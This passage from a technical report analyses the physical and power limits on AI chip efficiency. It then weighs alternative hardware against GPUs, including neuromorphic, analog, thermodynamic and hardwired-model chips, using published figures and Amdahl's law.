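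This is strong evidence against a plateau in 2026 but only weak evidence about 2027, the second of the two years Dettmers allowed. It also doesn't show that better GPUs caused the improvement, because companies spent much more on chips and found better training methods, and they don't publish enough to separate the effects. For the same reason, the record is consistent with Fu's prediction about models from newer clusters but doesn't confirm it.

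The fourth premise has a separate problem, which is that improvements in GPUs have never come close to offsetting the cost of scaling. Training computation has grown much faster than arithmetic per dollar, and developers have covered most of the difference by spending more. If chips stopped improving, spending would have to grow fivefold a year instead of about 3.4-fold to keep the same pace. Developers would reach the limits of their budgets sooner, but the chips themselves would not make larger runs impossible.

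### How far are chips from the physical floor?

A chip turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and thermodynamics sets a minimum for this. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least

k × T × ln 2 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

at room temperature, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. A Rubin GPU running at its peak BF16 rate uses about 10⁻¹² joules, or 1 picojoule, for each multiplication and addition. That is about 350 million times Landauer's limit for a single bit.

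The comparison exaggerates the room for improvement because a multiplication and addition involves thousands of switching events, and each needs much more than the minimum energy to work reliably. As Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* explains, once the energy of a switch falls to the scale of random heat motion, heat can flip it by accident. In a simple model, the chance of this is e^(−E/kT), where E is the switching energy. If each of Rubin's 336 billion transistors switches a billion times a second, E must be about 64 kT, over 90 times Landauer's limit, to keep the chip below one error a year. At 1,000 to 10,000 switching events per multiply-add, Rubin uses roughly 400 to 4,000 times this more realistic minimum.

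Real chips also lose energy in their wires and through leakage, which is current that flows even when a transistor is off. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu included both losses in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023). They estimated that chips made with CMOS, the standard way of building digital circuits from transistors, could become about 200 times as efficient as they were then. If arithmetic per watt keeps growing by 55 percent a year, chips would reach that limit in about 12 years, around 2035. Far more than one or two years of improvement is therefore physically possible, although engineers may not find a practical way to achieve all of it.

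Wires are harder to improve than transistors. Sending a bit along a wire takes an energy of C × V² to charge the wire, where C is its capacitance and V is the voltage. Smaller transistors have less capacitance, but a narrower wire still has about 0.2 picofarads per millimetre, because the gaps between wires shrink along with the wires. Designers also use the space they save to add more circuits, so data still has to cross a chip of the same size. Lowering the voltage would save energy, but transistors stop switching cleanly when the voltage is too low.

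At 0.7 volts, charging one millimetre of wire takes about 0.1 picojoules. Moving a 16-bit number 10 millimetres across a chip takes about 4 picojoules on average, because most of the bits don't require recharging their wire. That is four times the energy Rubin uses for a complete multiply-add, and fetching the number from HBM takes even more.

This supports Dettmers's first two premises, but those premises also allow other conclusions. In lecture slides, Hoefler (2025) calls moving data the most expensive part of AI, then discusses ways to shrink the data and cut costs 1,000-fold. Engineers can also stack memory closer to the arithmetic units or reuse each number more often once it arrives.

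### Electric power as a limit

Even an efficient chip needs electricity, and the total supply limits how much computation a company can do:

total operations = power × time × operations per joule

Koparkar (2026) writes in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* that power already limits AI data centres. Nvidia uses this point to sell more efficient chips.

The largest known training run, GPT-6 Astra's, took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Finishing it in three months would take about 130,000 B200 GPUs at 40 percent utilization in BF16. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the server and cooling, they would draw 200 to 260 megawatts. If training computation grows fivefold a year and arithmetic per watt grows by 55 percent a year, the power for the largest run grows 3.2-fold a year. That power would reach 10 gigawatts around the end of 2029 and 100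 gigawatts two years later, which is about a fifth of average US electricity use. Running models for customers would take additional power.

Growth in training runs would therefore probably have to slow by the early 2030s, even if chips kept improving at their usual rate. Longer runs or better algorithms could delay this. Shorter number formats would also delay it, but only until developers had adopted them throughout training.

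Before then, electricity is more likely to delay new data centres than to make them unaffordable. A GPU that needs 2 kilowatts uses about 17,500 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs $1,750 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the GPU itself costs tens of thousands of dollars. A company can therefore pay twice the usual price for power without changing its total costs much. *Is Almost Everyone Wrong about America's AI Power Problem?* (2025) argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. But money can't remove every delay, because power plants and grid connections take years to build.

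If the power supply stopped growing, progress would depend on how quickly chips became more energy-efficient. At the rates Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, the amount of arithmetic a fixed power supply could support would double in less than two years, but memory bandwidth would take almost four. Companies could expand training about twice as fast as decode, unless new models read less data for each token.

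## Would a different kind of computer serve AI better?

If electricity becomes the limit, the most direct remedy would be a computer that does the same work with far less of it. Some researchers think this means giving up abstractions that the whole computing stack relies on, because a learning system may not need the guarantees those abstractions provide.

### The case for new abstractions

A conventional computer gives programs exact digital arithmetic, a memory separate from the processor, and the same result on every copy of the chip. Providing these takes energy, because transistors must run at voltages high enough to overcome random noise, data must move between memory and processor, and designs must compensate for small manufacturing differences between chips. A neural network still works with its weights rounded to four bits, so it might also work on circuits that are noisy or not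 quite identical.

*AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a ten-year programme aimed at making AI training and inference 1,000 times as efficient. Its 30 authors come from universities and from companies such as Nvidia, Google and OpenAI. They want new abstractions that show software how much energy each movement of data uses, whereas today's abstractions mostly count operations. They also want algorithms that tolerate noise, so that engineers can build less exact but more efficient circuits.

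A thousandfold gain in ten years means doubling efficiency every year. Arithmetic per watt on Nvidia's GPUs has grown by 55 percent a year, which would give an 80-fold gain in a decade, and the estimate described earlier suggests that physical limits allow a gain of about 200-fold. But Chen and colleagues measure success in "intelligence per joule", which also rises when models improve. Better algorithms could supply the missing factor of 12, so the goal doesn't by itself require a new kind of computer.

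In 2022, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed a more radical change. As *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) recounts, he described a system that learns to use the unknown quirks of one device, such as irregularities in its connections. Hinton called this computation mortal because its weights are useless on any other device, so it "dies with the hardware". Ordinary software is immortal in this sense because any chip with the right instruction set can run it.

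According to *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024), a device whose own physics performs a computation could use much less energy than a digital chip, which imitates the computation by switching many transistors. *Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence may need this approach.

The drawback of a mortal computer is that nobody can copy what it has learned, so a new machine would have to learn from scratch or from another machine's answers. By contrast, copying the trained weights of Llama 3 70B over a 50-gigabyte-per-second link takes three seconds. Data parallelism would fail too, because chips can combine their gradients only if each weight has the same effect on all of them. Backpropagation is also a poor fit, since it requires knowing exactly what each part of the network computes. Other learning rules suit such devices better, but on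 digital hardware they don't necessarily perform as well as backpropagation.

### What the comparison with the brain leaves out

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly a hundredth of what one Rubin GPU uses. *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, quotes the common argument that AI needs orders of magnitude more energy than natural intelligence.

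Training a model takes far more energy than a brain uses while learning. At the 200 to 260 megawatts estimated earlier, three months of training for GPT-6 Astra would take about 440 to 570 gigawatt-hours. A brain uses 4.4 megawatt-hours in its first 25 years, about 100,000 times less. But each person has to learn separately, while a developer can copy a trained model. Once the copies together do the work of 130,000 people, the training energy per worker is no higher than what a brain uses in those 25 years. The comparison also leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain.

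The brain may be no more energy-efficient than digital chips at using what has already been learned. The server from the memory example, with eight B200s running Llama 3.1 405B, uses less than one joule per token at 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per GPU and 18,800 tokens per second. A person speaking at 150 words a minute produces about three tokens a second, and the brain uses about six joules per token. With long contexts, the server's output falls to 585 tokens per second, and each token takes 20 to 27 joules. These are best cases for the server, and a person's words may be worth more than the model's. The brain is also seeing, hearing and controlling a body at the same time. Still, the figures don't show that digital chips waste so much energy that only a brain-like machine could fix the problem.

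### Brain-inspired spiking chips

Most of the brain's neurons are silent at any moment, and neuromorphic chips are designed to save energy in the same way. A spiking neuron keeps a running total of its inputs that slowly leaks away, and it sends a signal only when the total passes a threshold. For example, with a threshold of 1 and a 10 percent leak at each step, successive inputs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 bring the total to 0.4, 0.86 and then 1.07, so the neuron fires at the third step. Each core of a neuromorphic chip stores the weights for its own neurons and does little work until a signal arrives.

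Intel's Loihi 2 works this way, though its signals can also carry numbers. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapts a language model with 370 million weights to the chip. Almost every weight matrix in the model contains only −c, 0 and c for some constant c, so additions replace multiplications. The table gives the paper's results for one user and texts of 8,000 tokens. The main baseline is Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small chip for devices such as robots.

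| Hardware | Model | Decode (tokens/s) | Decode (mJ per token) | Prefill (tokens/s) | Prefill (mJ per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | MatMul-free, 370 million weights | 41.5 | 405 | 6,632 | 3.7 |
| Jetson Orin Nano | Qwen2, 500 million weights | 15.4 | 839 | 3,861 | 4.4 |
| H100 | MatMul-free, 370 million weights | 13.2 | 9,900 | 51,600 | 1.4 |

The H100 is mostly idle when it decodes for one user. In prefill, when it processes the prompt's tokens in parallel, it is almost eight times as fast as Loihi 2 and uses less than half the energy. Loihi 2's advantage is therefore in devices that serve one person, not in data centres that serve many.

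Even that advantage is uncertain, because the Loihi figures are estimates from a preliminary implementation, and the GPUs ran 16-bit models while Loihi used 8-bit weights. Qwen2 is also a better model, averaging 51.1 percent on six language tests against 39.6 percent for the MatMul-free model. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) cites a larger advantage for a similar Loihi system, with energy use up to ten times lower than that of small GPUs.

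Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, tried to make the same model faster on Loihi by training it to produce more zeros. Loihi can skip the weights that a zero would multiply, while a GPU gains little from scattered zeros. The training made about 80 percent of the model's operations unnecessary, which would make it five times as fast, and sending fewer messages between chips would add another 7 percent. Richter and colleagues calculated the resulting speed of 224 tokens per second from the older Loihi measurements and did not run the sparse model on the chip. The model's average score on reasoning tests fell from 41.9 to 39.7 percent.

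Many claims about spiking models rest on weaker evidence. In *SpikeBill*, Oh and Lee (2026) surveyed 17 papers on large spiking models and found that none had measured energy on a neuromorphic chip. Most counted the additions and multiplied by the energy of one addition. But the chip also has to read a weight from memory for each addition, which takes about 26 times as much energy as the addition itself. In Oh and Lee's simulation of Loihi 2, three published models used at least 10 to 26 times the reported energy, and 30 to 78 times under typical assumptions. The simulator's result for one published Loihi workload was 11 to 22 times too low, so actual energy use could be higher still.

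Spiking neurons are also hard to train. Each neuron's state depends on its own past, as in a recurrent network, and its all-or-nothing signal gives backpropagation little usable gradient. Developers therefore simplify the neurons and train on GPUs. *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) converted the ordinary transformer Qwen3-4B into a spiking model with five billion weights. This took under 7,000 GPU-hours on A100s, including a second version for images. The spiking model kept over 95 percent of the original's performance on general tests. In simulation, spiking circuits used 46 to 48 percent less power than ordinary 8-bit ones, which is a useful gain but far from a thousandfold.

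Building bigger neuromorphic machines doesn't reproduce the brain's efficiency either. Patel and Singh describe China's Darwin Monkey, which has two billion neurons and 100 billion connections and draws about 2,000 watts. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and far more connections per neuron, and it uses a hundredth of the power.

### Analog computing in memory

Analog chips attack the cost of moving weights. Engineers build a grid of wires with a memory cell at each crossing, and store each weight as the cell's conductance, which is how easily current flows through it. Inputs arrive as voltages on the rows. Each cell passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance, and the currents in a column add up on the shared wire:

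current in a column = V₁G₁ + V₂G₂ + V₃G₃ + …

For example, inputs of 0.1 and 0.2 volts through conductances of 10 and 5 microsiemens give a total current of 1 + 1 = 2 microamps. A grid multiplies a vector by a matrix in one step without moving any weights, which suits decode well.

The rest of the computer is digital, so the chip has to convert every input to a voltage and every result back to a number. Xu and colleagues warn that the converters and the calibration can cancel the energy savings. The cells are also imprecise, and their conductance drifts over time. Attention multiplies by keys and values that change with every token, so the chip would have to keep rewriting its cells to hold them.

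One way to deal with noise in analog chips is to choose a model that tolerates it. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary language models with diffusion models of similar size, which start from a masked text and refine it over several rounds. In tests that included measurements on a cluster of 16 analog flash chips, the diffusion models tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much noise in their weights. Ordinary models build on any mistake because they commit to each token at once, whereas diffusion models can wait until more of the context is clear. The result solves part of the noise problem, but it is not a gain in speed or energy efficiency over a GPU.

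Analog tests have also used small models. The largest models in the earlier language-model work listed in *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) had one to three billion weights. Density is improving, and *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026) describes a flash design that holds 4.8 million weights per square millimetre. At that density, a model with 70 billion weights would need about 14,600 square millimetres, the area of 18 large GPU dies, and a model with a trillion weights would need about 260 such dies.

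### Probabilistic and thermodynamic chips

Language models choose each token at random according to calculated probabilities, and image generators start from random noise. Digital chips have to compute this randomness, although their transistors produce random noise naturally. Thermodynamic chips use that noise directly, in units that *Thermodynamic Computing Becomes Cool*, in Communications of the ACM, calls probabilistic bits.

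A probabilistic bit, or pbit, keeps flipping between 0 and 1. Its neighbours influence how often it is 1:

probability of 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−input))

Each pbit's input is a weighted sum of its neighbours' values. When the input is 0, the pbit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and when the input is 2, it is 1 about 88 percent of the time. If training sets the weights well, the pbits settle into patterns that resemble the training data, and reading the chip gives a random sample of those patterns.

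Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) describes Z1, a chip that the American company has finished designing. The chip has 269,568 pbits, each connected to 16 neighbours, and by the company's figures it takes more than 50 million samples a second on less than one watt. Customers are due to get early access in 2027.

Extropic didn't design Z1 for transformers, but it has tried to fit similar models to the chip. In September, Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) estimated that running these models would take less than a hundredth of the energy used by an H100. The models average many samples to get ordinary numbers from the pbits, and leave the operations that Z1 can't perform to an FPGA, a digital chip with reconfigurable circuits. The estimate is the company's own, and customers can't yet test the chip.

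Sparse wiring is the main constraint. Each result in the multiplication at the start of this report depended on 8,000 inputs, but in Extropic's main design each result depends on only four. Its models therefore have to be very different from today's transformers. Scale is also a problem. Each Z1 has 215,904 adjustable connection strengths, so the billion-pbit cluster Extropic plans for 2027 would hold about 800 million at a time, which is fewer than the number of weights in a small language model.

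### Chips with the weights built in

The Canadian company Taalas keeps exact digital arithmetic and gives up flexibility. Its HC1 chip has the weights of one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, built into its circuits, so it never has to fetch them from memory. Users can still set the context length and adapt the model with small sets of extra weights.

Bajic's *The path to ubiquitous AI* reports that Taalas's HC1 chip generates 17,000 tokens per second for one user. The Weekly Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives about 2,000 for Cerebras and 600 for Groq on the same model. Taalas said its chip was 73 times as fast as Nvidia's H200 and used a tenth of the power, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). Those figures imply 730 times as many tokens per joule.

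But this comparison assumes that each chip serves a single user. By the roofline formula, an H200 serving about 200 users with short texts could produce up to 60,000 tokens per second in total. If HC1's total output is also 17,000 tokens per second, its advantage in energy per token would shrink to about threefold. The model is also slightly less accurate on HC1 than on a GPU, because HC1 stores the weights in three and six bits. Taalas says its second chip, HC2, will use standard four-bit numbers.

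Every new model needs new chips. Taalas says making them takes about two months, because only two of the chip's more than 100 manufacturing layers change. That is far quicker than the usual design cycle, but the old chips become worthless once customers want a better model. HC2 is meant for models of about 20 billion weights, so one with 1.6 trillion, like DeepSeek-V4, would need around 80 chips. The approach may suit small models that rarely change, such as one that guesses tokens for a larger model to check.

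### Why a 100-fold faster component can give a twofold gain

Analog and thermodynamic chips speed up only some of a model's operations. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on the whole:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the new component covers, and s is how many times faster it does that part. If a component is 100 times faster but covers half the original time, the total time falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.005, a speedup of 1.98.

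| Share of the work covered | Speedup with a 100-fold faster component | Speedup if that part took no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 91 | 1,000 |

In the measurements described earlier, matrix multiplication took 65 to 72 percent of the time in a decode step on Nvidia's H200. An analog unit that did all of it 100 times faster would make decode 2.8 to 3.5 times faster, before counting any time for converting between digital and analog signals. The speedup would probably be even smaller, because the multiplications in attention are hard to move to an analog unit.

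The same formula applies to energy. A single new component could reach Chen and colleagues' thousandfold goal only if it replaced parts that account for 99.9 percent of the energy use and used no energy itself. This is a good reason for their plan to change every layer together. It also favours designs that handle the whole model, as Taalas's chip does.

### Can a rival catch up with GPUs?

None of these four alternatives has trained or run a frontier-scale model. HC1 has eight billion weights and can't train models, while DeepSeek-V4 has 200 times as many weights. *SpikingBrain* (2025) describes the largest model with brain-inspired features, which has 76 billion weights, but its developers trained it on hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX.

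GPUs' arithmetic per watt grows 55 percent a year, which compounds to 4.6-fold over the three and a half years that OpenAI's Jalapeño is expected to take from first design to high-volume production. A rival that takes as long to develop must start with more than a 4.6-fold lead to still be ahead when it reaches production. Loihi 2's twofold energy advantage over the Jetson equals about 19 months of GPU progress. Extropic's estimate of a 100-fold advantage is relative to the H100, a chip from 2022, and the same trend would cut it to about 11-fold by 2027. Rivals also have to beat other kinds of new digital chips, such as Jalapeño, which on several leading open models outperformed every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip that Shan and colleagues had been able to test.

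Supporters of new hardware can reply that this reflects the hardware lottery, since the huge market for GPUs pays for their improvement. Seol argues that these economics count against neuromorphic designs. Taalas had spent only $30 million when it released HC1, so the alternatives have had little chance to mature. Most tests also run something close to a transformer on the new machine, and Extropic expects its best models to be ones nobody has invented yet.

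The reply explains the lack of investment better than it shows a hidden advantage. Spiking models simulated on GPUs roughly match transformers but don't surpass them, so the case for spiking chips depends on energy use, for which there are few measurements. The lottery argument is stronger for mortal computation, whose learning rules are meant to exploit the physics of a particular device. A digital simulation can easily miss what that physics would contribute.

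Designers of conventional chips can also adopt the best ideas from rival designs. They already use four-bit numbers, which exploit AI's tolerance for error, and they are moving memory closer to the arithmetic circuits. IBM's NorthPole chip does this with ordinary digital circuits and is up to five times as energy-efficient as an H100 at recognizing images, according to Patel and Singh. AMD agreed in August to buy Taalas and plans to install Taalas's chips next to GPUs in the same racks. In such a rack, a new kind of chip can take over one job at a time without first having to run everything a GPU can.
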